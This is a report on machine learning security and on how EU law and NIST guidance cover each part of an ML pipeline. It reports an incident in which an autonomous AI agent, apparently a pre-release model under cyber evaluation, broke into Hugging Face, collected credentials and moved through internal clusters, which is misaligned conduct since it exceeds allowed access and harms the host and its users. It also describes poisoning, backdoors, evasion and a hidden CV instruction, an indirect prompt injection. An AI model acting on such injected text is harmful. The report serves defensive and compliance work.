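# Security rules and standards for machine learning systems: what they cover beyond the trained model

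## The parts of a machine learning system and what a security rule can protect

In machine learning, engineers collect examples of a task instead of writing out rules for it. A training program then adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the software handles those examples well. For a spam filter, the examples are many emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. For a language model, they are a large amount of text, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. The trained model consists of the finished weights and the configuration needed to run them.

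The trained model is only one part of what a company using machine learning runs. The full pipeline extends from data collection through training and deployment to monitoring and retraining. Customers use an AI system, which is a product or service that combines one or more models with ordinary software. Attackers can target any stage of the pipeline. Someone who wants a hiring tool to favour a certain candidate might tamper with its training examples, break into the computers it trains on, or look for wording that it overrates, without altering the tool.

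Laws and standards on AI security differ in how much of this chain they cover, and their titles don't reliably indicate their coverage. To judge them, a reader needs a list of the parts, a vocabulary for the attacks, and a way to grade what a rule requires for each part.

### Four kinds of attack

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy that provides a usable vocabulary for attacks on machine learning systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 100-2e2025) sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the damage the attacker wants to do, and what the attacker knows and controls. The document creates no legal duty to follow it.

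What the attacker controls is the most useful of these for deciding what a security rule should cover. Some attackers can alter training data, others the source code, and others the documents that a model reads while it runs. Many can only send the model queries and look at the answers. Each of these abilities involves a particular part of the pipeline, so a list of attacks can be used to identify the parts that need protection.

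Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the model learns. The attacker inserts or alters examples, or flips their labels. Crude poisoning ruins the model for everyone, and developers usually notice the drop in accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the result for only a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to give a chosen answer when the input contains a trigger. In the first such attack, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them, and the classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen. In "clean-label" attacks, the poisoned examples carry correct labels but still change what the model learns.

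In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with a pretrained model that the victim gets from someone else and builds on. Backdoors planted this way can survive both the victim's further training and extra safety training. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any poisoning attack in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. This includes attacks on federated learning, where many participants train a shared model together and some send malicious updates.

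Evasion leaves the model as it is. The attacker crafts an input, an adversarial example, that makes the trained model err. In the classic version the attacker knows the model *f* completely, starts from a genuine input *x*, and looks for the smallest change *δ* that produces a chosen wrong answer *t*:

minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate which way to change each pixel, and one without it can estimate this from the model's answers, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods. Real attackers seem to use simpler techniques. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which relied on cropping, masking, blurring and similar tricks.

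Confidentiality attacks, which NIST's taxonomy classifies under "privacy", extract training data or the model itself from a system. The simplest question for an attacker is whether a given person's record was in the training set. Training lowers the model's loss, a measure of its error, on the examples it trains on, so an unusually low loss suggests that a record was among them. In one widely used attack, the attacker concludes that a record was in the training set if its loss is below the average loss on training examples. Attackers can sometimes also recover passages of training text from language models, including email addresses and phone numbers.

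### The seven components

A hypothetical firm that sells employers a service for screening job applicants illustrates the parts of the pipeline. The firm started with an open-weight language model, one whose developer has published the weights for download. It then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 200,000 past job applications labelled by a contractor. The firm trains and serves the model in a rented cloud and retrains it every quarter on hiring outcomes.

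The first component, data and labels, includes the training examples, their labels, and the data that engineers hold back for testing. Developers rarely control all of it. A large public dataset is often a list of links to files on other people's servers, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the linked web domains and swap the content. At the invented firm, applicants wrote the applications and a contractor wrote the labels, so outsiders had shaped what the model would learn before the firm's engineers started work.

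The next parts are the pretrained model that a developer starts from and the third-party libraries that the code depends on. Suppliers control these, and the customer mostly takes them on trust. The usual attacks are model poisoning and malicious code in a library. A poisoned model is arguably harder to catch, because a programmer can check open-source code by reading it, which nobody can do with several billion weights.

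The third component is the training code and infrastructure, which consists of the scripts, the settings, the machines and the credentials that give access to them. A firm that rents its computing shares control with the cloud provider. The provider owns the hardware, and the firm decides who may log in. Many attacks on this component are ordinary break-ins, but some are more unusual. In the "Dropout Attack", the adversary lowers the model's accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating only the randomness that the training program uses.

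Training produces the trained model, which in practice is a set of files. The developer controls the model unless it publishes the weights, and then anyone with a copy can change that copy. An attacker with access to the files can copy, alter or replace them. Evasion and extraction attacks also target the model, but they don't require access to the files.

Those attacks arrive through the serving infrastructure and interfaces: the servers that run the model, and the web page or programming interface (API) that carries inputs in and answers out. Here too, a cloud provider often owns the servers, and the firm that offers the service configures them. An attacker can break in, or can send inputs designed to use so much computing time and energy that the service slows for everybody. An attacker also learns more from an interface that returns a confidence score with each answer than from one that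 returns only the answer.

Systems built on language models have a sixth component, made up of prompts, retrieval stores and connected tools. The application's developer writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software places before the user's text. A retrieval store is a collection of documents from which the software adds relevant passages to the model's input. Tools let the model act, for example by sending email or running code. Vassilev and colleagues explain that these systems are vulnerable because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A person who controls a document can therefore hide instructions in it, an attack called indirect prompt injection. For example, a job applicant could put an invisible line in a CV telling the model to rank it first, which would harm the employer using the system. In one experiment, a single poisoned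 document in a retrieval store let the attacker influence the output.

The last parts are monitoring, logs and retraining. The operator usually controls these, but their content comes from users, which gives attackers a second way to poison the model. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and updated it in real time from its conversations; users poisoned it in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. In both cases the attackers waited until the model was in service and relied on the next update. The invented firm updates its model only once a quarter, so it has time to check the new data first if it assigns someone to do so.

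### Conventional security, and two ways to steal a model

Attacks such as poisoning and evasion exploit how a model learns or computes, and protection against them is machine-learning-specific (ML-specific) security. Conventional security is the protection that any software needs, such as access control, encryption and patching. NIST AI 100-2e2025, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers the ML-specific side and leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is reasonable, but an assessor who treats the document as a complete checklist may never check who holds the password to the training cluster.

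The division applies to attacks more neatly than to defences. Restricting who can edit a dataset is a conventional security measure, but it is also one of the better protections against targeted poisoning, against which purely statistical defences are weak. The main difference between the two kinds of security is what a defender can prove. Modern cryptography often rests on algorithms with formal proofs of security under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in common use, and proposed defences have a poor record. In one study, researchers bypassed 13 of them using attacks tailored to each. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, is one partial exception. It gives a provable guarantee against changes below a certain size, but only for some inputs, and it reduces accuracy. The drafters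 of a rule can therefore sensibly require a firm to encrypt its weights, but they have to settle for requiring tests of a model's resistance to adversarial examples, because they cannot sensibly require a model that none will fool.

One and the same loss can come from either side. Take the theft of a model.

The conventional route is to break into the place where the weights are stored. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from Hugging Face, a large host of models and datasets, shows how far an intruder can get. It describes an intrusion that the company detected that July. When the company's software processed a malicious dataset, the dataset exploited two flaws to run code on the processing machine. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent, then took control of the machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and over a weekend moved into several internal clusters. Five days after the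 disclosure, OpenAI said that its own pre-release models had caused the incident while it was evaluating their cyber capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but it did not report a stolen model and found no evidence of tampering with its public models. An intruder with cluster credentials can usually make an exact copy of any weights the cluster stores. The dataset was used to attack the computer that opened it, which did not require poisoning a model through training.

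The other route is to ask the model many questions and train a second model on the answers. Published results suggest that a thief cannot in general recover an exact copy this way, and that even a functionally equivalent copy can require a prohibitive amount of computation. But a thief may be content with a model that performs about as well. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying capabilities of its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and Anthropic describes it as a common and legitimate method that laboratories use to make cheaper versions of their own models. This case was an attack because the companies allegedly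 distilled another company's models and used fraudulent accounts to get access.

This route is also hard to close because the exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account, which a busy but honest customer could easily reach. Encryption and access control on the weights would have made no difference, since nobody touched the weights. The relevant defences are limits on queries, checks on who opens accounts, and detection of patterns across many accounts, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined, well-funded attackers can get around limits and detection. Query limits, in turn, would not have slowed an intruder with cluster credentials. A rule that requires a firm to "protect the model against theft" may therefore leave one route open if the assessor has only the other in mind. In interviews for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer,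 Grosse and colleagues, 2022), practitioners often blurred the line between ML-specific and conventional threats.

### Three ways to set the scope of a rule

Drafters have to decide what a rule covers before they decide what it requires, and one way is to name an object. A rule about the model covers the weights and perhaps little else. A rule about the AI system also covers the prompts and the interface. A rule about the product covers what the invented firm supplies to employers, but not the cluster on which the firm trained the model, unless the drafters extend the duty to how the firm makes the product. A rule about the organisation covers staff, suppliers and offices, and may contain nothing specific to machine learning.

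What a security rule covers depends heavily on its definitions, and the terms are often used loosely. Vassilev and colleagues state that they use "AI technology", "AI system" and "AI applications" interchangeably, and that "system" can sometimes mean the surrounding organisation or society. This ambiguity is harmless in a taxonomy, but in a law it could determine whether a labelling contractor's laptop is in scope.

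Drafters can also set a rule's scope by listing the attacks that a firm must withstand. This makes the firm think about an adversary, but the rule doesn't cover attacks that the list omits. A list of poisoning, evasion and extraction, read literally, would not include the Hugging Face intrusion, even though that attack came in through a dataset.

The remaining way is to go by life-cycle stage, with duties for design, training, deployment and operation. In practice rule-makers mix the methods. NIST has a project to produce overlays, which are selections of security controls from its general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. As described in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the overlays divide first by use case, such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running a single AI agent, and also address named components, among them training and test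 data, model weights and configuration settings. ("Super Intelligence" replaced "AI" in the project's name in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to change the term.)

A security rule can address every stage of the life cycle and still leave some components unprotected. For example, a rule might have one requirement for each of four stages: screen the data collected, test the trained model against adversarial examples, restrict access to the interface at deployment, and keep logs in operation. Its drafters could truthfully say that it covers the whole life cycle. But each requirement concerns only one component, so the rule covers at most four of the seven. It omits the pretrained model, the training infrastructure, and the prompts, retrieval stores and tools.

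A broader rule, such as "manage security risks at every stage", would not obviously help. It covers all seven components in principle but names none of them. The hypothetical firm could write a careful risk assessment for each stage without mentioning the contractor who labelled its data, and still have a fair argument that it had complied.

### Named, required, checkable

An assessor therefore needs to know how far a given rule goes for each component. Three levels are enough to record this. The clauses in the table are invented, and all concern training data.

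| Level | What the rule contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The component appears in the text, but nobody has to do anything about it | "Risks may arise from training data, models and interfaces." |
| Binding requirement | Somebody must act on the component | "The developer shall protect training data against tampering." |
| Checkable criterion | Somebody must act, and evidence will show whether they did | "The developer shall record a cryptographic hash of every training file and verify it before each training run." |

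A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Two assessors looking at the same records should agree on whether the developer checked the hashes, but they could disagree about whether the developer "protected" the data.

Not every "shall" at the middle level binds everyone. A law binds whoever falls within its scope, but a voluntary standard binds only an organisation that has undertaken to follow it, for instance in a contract or to obtain a certificate. So a grade means little without a note of who has the duty and what creates it. NIST's taxonomy discusses training data at length and gives detailed advice, but for legal purposes training data stays at the first level.

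A checkable criterion is not necessarily a good one. Rule-makers find it easiest to write criteria for conventional safeguards, and where no reliable defence exists they can do little more than require a test and a record of the result. The hash clause would also miss poisoning that happened before the firm recorded its hashes. If the contractor's staff had already flipped labels by then, every later check would pass, because the checks only show whether the data has changed since the hashes were recorded.

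## Working out which rules apply, to whom and from when

The first step of an assessment is to list the rules and standards that apply, whom each one binds, and from what date, because an assessor can't grade a requirement without knowing whether it binds the firm. To make this list, the assessor needs to know who developed the system and whose name it carries, who uses it and in which country, which sector each company works in and how many people it employs, and when the system first went on sale. Engineers often don't know these facts, so the assessor may have to ask the sales and legal departments.

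### How much force a text has

Laws have the most force. An EU regulation applies directly to every company within its scope. An EU directive requires member states to pass their own laws. Companies have to follow these national laws, which can differ from country to country.

A harmonised standard is voluntary, but it has a legal effect that other standards lack. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that the firm meets the legal requirement until someone shows otherwise. A firm that uses its own method has to show that it meets the requirement.

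The presumption applies only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", according to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies. By October 2026, the Commission had cited only one standard, EN 18286, for the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, so following it gives a firm no presumption for the Act's separate cybersecurity requirement. The remaining standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

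Standards that the Commission has not cited, including most of those from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), give no presumption of conformity, though a certificate may still persuade a customer. Guidance such as NIST's taxonomy of attacks carries even less weight. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act don't bind companies either, but the amended Act requires member states to take them into account when they set and enforce penalties, so ignoring them is riskier than ignoring a NIST document.

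A contract can make any of these texts binding. If a hospital's software contract requires the supplier to apply a named NIST catalogue of controls, the hospital can enforce that duty without a regulator, usually by ending the contract or claiming damages. Procurement rules have the same effect on a larger scale. If a government tells its agencies to buy only from suppliers that meet a certain standard, every firm that wants their business has to meet it. An assessor who reads only statutes will miss these duties. The wording of the contract also determines which components the duties cover, which may be very few.

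### Provider, deployer and model developer

Duties under the AI Act depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. An employer that builds a screening tool and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer, even if it never sells the tool.

Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. A Canadian vendor is therefore within scope if a Spanish employer relies on its system's rankings.

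A company that develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the market has a further role, that of model provider, with duties that have applied since August 2025. In the running example, this is the developer of the open-weight language model. The invented screening firm fine-tuned that model, so it may have become a model provider too. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note, points out that the Act doesn't specify whether it has. The working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

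By a rough calculation, the firm is far below that threshold. Suppose each of its 200,000 applications comes to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and training passes over them three times, for a total of 600 million tokens. A current open-weight model may have trained on 15 trillion. For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning used about 0.004% of the original compute, against a threshold of 33%. Hardly any firm that adapts a model to a single task will cross it. The screening firm is still a provider, but of an AI system rather than a model, because it built a product around the model and sells it under its own name.

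Most of the Act's security duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and EVS, the Estonian standards body, gives hiring and employment as a key example. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess it. Providers can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk if they document their reasoning before launch. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and a tool that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly does this. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, can help with harder cases.

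The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market, but its requirements still cover how a high-risk system was trained. The amended Article 10, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires providers to develop high-risk systems on data sets that meet quality criteria. To show that it met this requirement, a provider needs to be able to account for its training data at launch.

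### How a customer becomes a provider

A company can also become a provider without building anything from scratch. Under Article 25(1), set out with the latest amendments in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, any distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations if it does one of the following:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
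- it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that puts its own brand on the screening service meets the first condition, though its contract with the vendor may divide the obligations differently.

The second condition depends on the definition of a substantial modification, which has two parts. A change counts if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects that compliance or alters the intended purpose. An employer that fine-tunes the tool on its own past hires could easily satisfy both parts. The definition also matters to the vendor, which retrains the tool every quarter, because a substantial modification requires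 a new conformity assessment. If the vendor describes the quarterly retraining, with limits, in its first assessment, an ordinary update should not count. How much a provider can plan for in advance is still unsettled. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the Commission was still working on guidelines for substantial modification.

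The third condition is the most likely to surprise a company. An employer might buy a general-purpose chatbot for drafting letters, and its recruiters might then start using it to rank CVs, which is an Annex III use. There is some doubt about whether they have "modified" its intended purpose, because the Act defines that as the use the provider intends, which an employer arguably can't change. But on that reading the condition would rarely apply, so a cautious assessor should treat the employer as a provider.

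Normally the original provider must help the new one, in this case the employer, by giving it technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can easily put that in its terms of use. The employer would then have all of a provider's obligations and very little of the information it needs to meet them.

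### The dates after the 2026 amendment

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules. The law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, bears the date of 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. (The European Parliament Research briefing gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.) The rules now apply from these dates:

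- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of a product law listed in Annex I, instead of 2 August 2027.

The postponement covers the classification rules, the technical requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers. These obligations include Article 25, so the employer with the chatbot does not become a provider before December 2027. The dates are fixed. The Commission had proposed tying them to the availability of standards and guidance, but the lawmakers rejected this, according to CERRE. If the cybersecurity standard is still missing on 2 December 2027, providers will have to show compliance without it.

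In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. That seems fair for Annex III systems, but less so for products. The amending law moved machinery into a part of Annex I where hardly any of the AI Act applies directly. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit specific AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where. Anyone assessing an AI system in a medical device, for example, will need to check those limits once they are set.

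If a provider lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Until then, a provider that has sold even one unit before that date can keep selling the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even without such a change.

This concession could matter more to the screening firm than the postponement. If the firm sells its service to one private employer before 2 December 2027 and doesn't change the design afterwards, that version may never come under the high-risk rules. It is unclear whether quarterly retraining counts as a design change. A recital to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but the definition of substantial modification refers to an initial conformity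 assessment, which a system launched before the deadline may never have had. A firm that wants to rely on the concession should keep evidence of its launch date and a record of every later change, because an assessor should not accept the launch date alone.

### Laws that bind the organisation

Other laws cover organisations and their computers, so their scope doesn't depend on whether they mention AI. Two such EU laws already apply. Directive (EU) 2022/2555 (NIS2) covers companies and public bodies in sectors that the EU considers important, such as energy, health, transport and cloud computing. Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial entities, and replaces NIS2's risk-management rules for them.

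NIS2 requires an organisation to manage risks to the network and information systems it uses for its operations or services. These systems include any device that automatically processes digital data, along with the data it stores and processes for its operation. The definition therefore covers training clusters and the servers that answer users' queries, as well as the weights and training examples stored on them. DORA uses the same definition, so a bank that trains a fraud model must protect the cluster and the files as it protects its payment system.

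NIS2 lists conventional security measures, including access control, encryption, backups, incident handling and supplier checks. These are suited to defending against a break-in at the training cluster but poorly suited to evasion, because an attacker who words a CV to fool the model has not tampered with any machine or stored file. An organisation could take every listed measure without ever testing its model against adversarial examples. Where NIS2 or DORA applies, the assessor has a firm legal basis for including the training and serving infrastructure in the scope, but only a weak one for demanding ML-specific tests.

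Many firms fall outside the EU's NIS2 directive, which generally applies only to organisations in listed sectors that have at least 50 staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. AI development is not a listed sector, so a small laboratory that trains and licenses models may have no duty under NIS2, even though a hospital that runs one of them does. Cloud providers of sufficient size are covered, and the directive's recitals count software as a service as cloud computing. A vendor with 80 staff that hosts its own product may therefore be within scope, though it could dispute whether its customers get access to a shared pool of computing resources, which is part of the definition of cloud computing. With 30 staff and a turnover of €4 million, the same vendor would be outside.

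The customer's sector also affects which rules apply. Suppose a clothing chain, a large hospital and a bank all buy the same screening service. The clothing chain is outside NIS2 and DORA. The hospital is under NIS2 and has to consider the security of its direct suppliers. The bank is under DORA, which requires its contracts for digital services to include certain terms, some of them on protecting data. The vendor isn't a financial entity, but signing the bank's contract binds it to those terms.

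### The four companies in the example

The table assumes a private employer in the EU and a screening service that the vendor first sells after the new rules start to apply. It includes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because job applications contain personal data.

| Instrument | Party bound | Object protected | Force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III high-risk rules | Provider (the vendor); deployer (the employer), with fewer duties | The AI system | Law | 2 December 2027 |
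| AI Act, Annex I high-risk rules | Provider, often the product's manufacturer; nobody in this example | The AI system in or as a product | Law | 2 August 2028 |
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors (the cloud company; possibly the vendor and the employer) | The organisation's network and information systems | National law under a directive | 18 October 2024, or later where a member state was late |
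| DORA | Financial entities (the employer, if it is a bank) | The entity's network and information systems | Law | 17 January 2025 |
| GDPR | Whoever decides on or carries out the processing of personal data (potentially all four) | Personal data | Law | 25 May 2018 |
| EN 18286 | Nobody, but a provider may choose it | The provider's quality management | Harmonised standard | 14 October 2026 |
| NIST guidance | Whoever accepts it in a contract | Whatever the contract names | Contract | Date in the contract |

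The vendor has the most to do. From December 2027 it must meet the AI Act's requirements for the whole system, including cybersecurity. In December 2026 it has no high-risk duties yet, and if it is small, its only binding security duties may come from the GDPR and its customers' contracts. An assessment done now should list current and future duties separately, so that nobody reports a failure to meet a future requirement as a current breach.

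The employer, as deployer, will have to follow the vendor's instructions for using the system, monitor it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It will also have to tell workers' representatives and the people affected about the system. Because the employer must follow the instructions, the vendor has some influence over what the employer has to secure. For example, if the instructions require the employer to restrict who can open the ranking screen, an employer that lets everyone open it is breaking the law.

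The cloud company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the screening system. It has obligations under NIS2 for its own platform, and financial supervisors can oversee it directly if they designate it as critical under DORA. None of this makes it responsible for the passwords that the vendor's engineers choose. Because the vendor's system depends on the cloud company's services, the AI Act will also require the two to agree in writing on information and assistance.

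The same requirement will apply to the labelling contractor from December 2027, but few other rules cover the contractor. Labelling is not a NIS2 sector. The GDPR requires the contractor to keep applicants' personal data secure, and that probably includes the labels for as long as they relate to identifiable people. If the vendor has properly anonymised the applications before sending them, that duty does not apply, and until December 2027 only the contract would oblige the contractor to protect the labels against tampering.

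## What the EU AI Act requires to be secured in a high-risk system

Article 15 of the AI Act sets the cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council left it unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full wording below a summary. The summary omits the important qualifier "where appropriate", so an assessor should quote the article itself.

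Under paragraph 1, a provider must design and develop a high-risk system so that it has an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life cycle. The duty applies to the AI system, which Osborne Clarke's consolidated text defines as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The service that ranks applicants for an employer clearly fits this definition, but the rented cluster on which the vendor trained the model fits less well because it doesn't do the ranking. However, an intruder on the cluster can change what the vendor sells, and the words "designed and developed" give an assessor some grounds to ask about it.

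### The general duty and the list of attacks

Paragraph 5 contains a general duty and a list. The general duty requires the system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The Act defines performance broadly, as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose, so a flood of computationally heavy queries that makes the screening service unusable probably counts as an attack on its performance.

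The words "unauthorised" and "alter" are also narrower than they look. An employee of the labelling contractor who flips labels to help a friend is arguably not "unauthorised", because they have permission to edit labels. The sensible answer is that nobody authorised false labels, but an assessor may have to argue for it. A thief who copies the weights does not "alter" anything, because the service works exactly as it did before.

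The list deals with "AI specific vulnerabilities". Each item belongs to one or more of the seven components, and each leaves something out.

| Item in the list | Component | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of the training data set (data poisoning) | Data and labels, including new data for retraining | Data held back for testing |
| Manipulation of pretrained components used in training (model poisoning) | Pretrained models | Third-party software libraries; pretrained models that the provider uses without further training |
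| Inputs that make the model err (adversarial examples) | The trained model, attacked through the interface or through retrieved documents | The servers, the stored prompts and the connected tools |
| Confidentiality attacks | The trained model and the training data | Arguably, theft by an ordinary break-in |
| Model flaws | The trained model | Unclear, because the Act doesn't define the term |

The Act's list of attacks leaves out test data because the Act defines testing data separately from training data. If an attacker plants a backdoor and also removes the test examples that would reveal it, the list covers only the planting of the backdoor.

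The words "used in training" matter for a growing number of products. Suppose a competitor of the screening firm sends each CV to another company's model with a long prompt and sells the result. If that model contains a backdoor, the competitor has not used a poisoned component in training, because it did no training.

The Act's list of AI-specific vulnerabilities includes "model flaws", a term that Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) single out as unclear in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The other items describe things an attacker does or makes, whereas a flaw is a weakness that may exist without an attacker. A broad reading could include almost anything wrong with a model, while a narrow one adds little to the rest of the list.

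Training code and infrastructure are the clearest omissions from the list. The Dropout Attack works through the randomness in training. It leaves the training data and any pretrained component unchanged, and the inputs that the finished model gets wrong are ordinary. The attack therefore matches no item on the list unless the damaged model counts as flawed. An intruder with stolen cluster credentials could even replace the finished weights without doing anything the list describes. The general duty might apply in both cases, because the outputs change, but only if a weakness in the cluster counts as a vulnerability of the *system*.

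The Act covers prompts, retrieval stores and connected tools slightly better. It defines input data as whatever the system receives or directly acquires and uses to produce an output. Retrieved documents and CVs both fit that definition, so an instruction hidden in either can count as an input designed to make the model err. But the list doesn't address the damage that a fooled model can do. If the vendor adds tools that email candidates and write to the employer's personnel database, the most useful safeguard would probably be to restrict what those tools may do, which Article 15 doesn't mention.

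The list is not exhaustive, since the provider's measures "shall include" those it names, and Nolte and colleagues read it the same way. An attack missing from the list is therefore not exempt. But an authority that objects to a badly protected training cluster has to rely on the general duty or on the "appropriate level" of cybersecurity in paragraph 1.

There is a reasonable argument that the Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems covers the infrastructure used to train them. The Act does not define cybersecurity, but it refers to certification schemes under the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which defines it as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and others affected by cyber threats. That definition would be a natural choice, and it would cover a training cluster, which is an information system. However, Article 55, on the most capable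 general-purpose models, expressly covers a model's physical infrastructure, which suggests that the drafters would have mentioned infrastructure in the high-risk rules if they had meant to include it. No authority or court has had to choose between these readings, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

### What "appropriate" leaves to the provider

"Where appropriate" lets the provider leave out measures against a listed attack that doesn't concern its system. A company that trains a small model from scratch on its own machines, for example, has no pretrained component to poison. The phrase also gives the provider some choice among the kinds of measure the article mentions: preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks. A provider that can't reliably prevent poisoning might put most of its effort into detecting it and restoring an earlier model.

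The other qualification, that technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", determines how strong the measures must be. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its risk management rules cover harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The resulting priorities may differ from those of a company's owners. If a rival copies the screening model, the vendor loses money, but applicants are harmed only if somebody uses the copy to recover their records or to find wording that the model overrates. If someone poisons the model so that it rejects older applicants, those applicants are harmed immediately, even though the vendor may not lose a customer for months. Under the Act, the vendor could therefore reasonably spend more on preventing poisoning than on preventing theft.

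It is less clear whether a small budget can justify weaker security. The GDPR requires companies to consider the cost of security measures, but Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't mention cost. "Relevant circumstances" could include the vendor's budget, or only the circumstances in which people use the system. It is safer to assume that a small vendor can choose cheaper methods but can't accept a greater risk to applicants.

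Article 8 requires providers to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A vendor therefore has to consider defences that its competitors routinely use, but authorities can't reasonably demand one that doesn't exist.

This leaves the provider with a lot of discretion, and in most cases nobody outside the company reviews its choices before launch. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the Act currently provides for independent assessment bodies only for biometric systems, so the vendor of a hiring tool, for example, assesses its own compliance. It must keep its documentation for ten years and demonstrate compliance if an authority makes a reasoned request, so the first outsider to read its reasoning may be an official investigating a complaint. An assessor working for the vendor or a customer can review those choices earlier by asking for a written reason for each listed attack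 the vendor decided not to address. Trust in the partner that supplied the data is a weak reason if the vendor can't say who at the partner is able to change a label.

### Whether the rest of the Act fills the gaps

Several other articles apply to the same systems, and a provider might hope to find the missing components there.

**Risk management.** Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, adopt measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't name any components. It refers to risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a foreseeable way. This wording covers a job applicant who hides text in a CV, but it doesn't clearly cover an intruder in the training cluster, who isn't using the system.

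The better reading is that the intrusion still creates a risk in intended use, because an employer that follows every instruction will get unfair rankings from a poisoned model. Article 9 therefore probably requires the vendor to consider attacks on training, but only so far as it can reasonably reduce the risk through design, development or technical information for customers. The same limit applies to the tools in the earlier example. If the employer decides which mailbox the system may send from, the vendor's share of the duty may be to warn the employer against granting too much access.

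Article 9 is most concrete about testing. Before launch, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has already defined, and the tests must ensure compliance with the Act's other technical requirements, including Article 15. For example, the provider of a CV-ranking system might require that hidden text raise an applicant by more than five places in at most one CV in 200. An assessor could check the results against that threshold, but because the provider chose it, the assessor also has to judge whether it is adequate.

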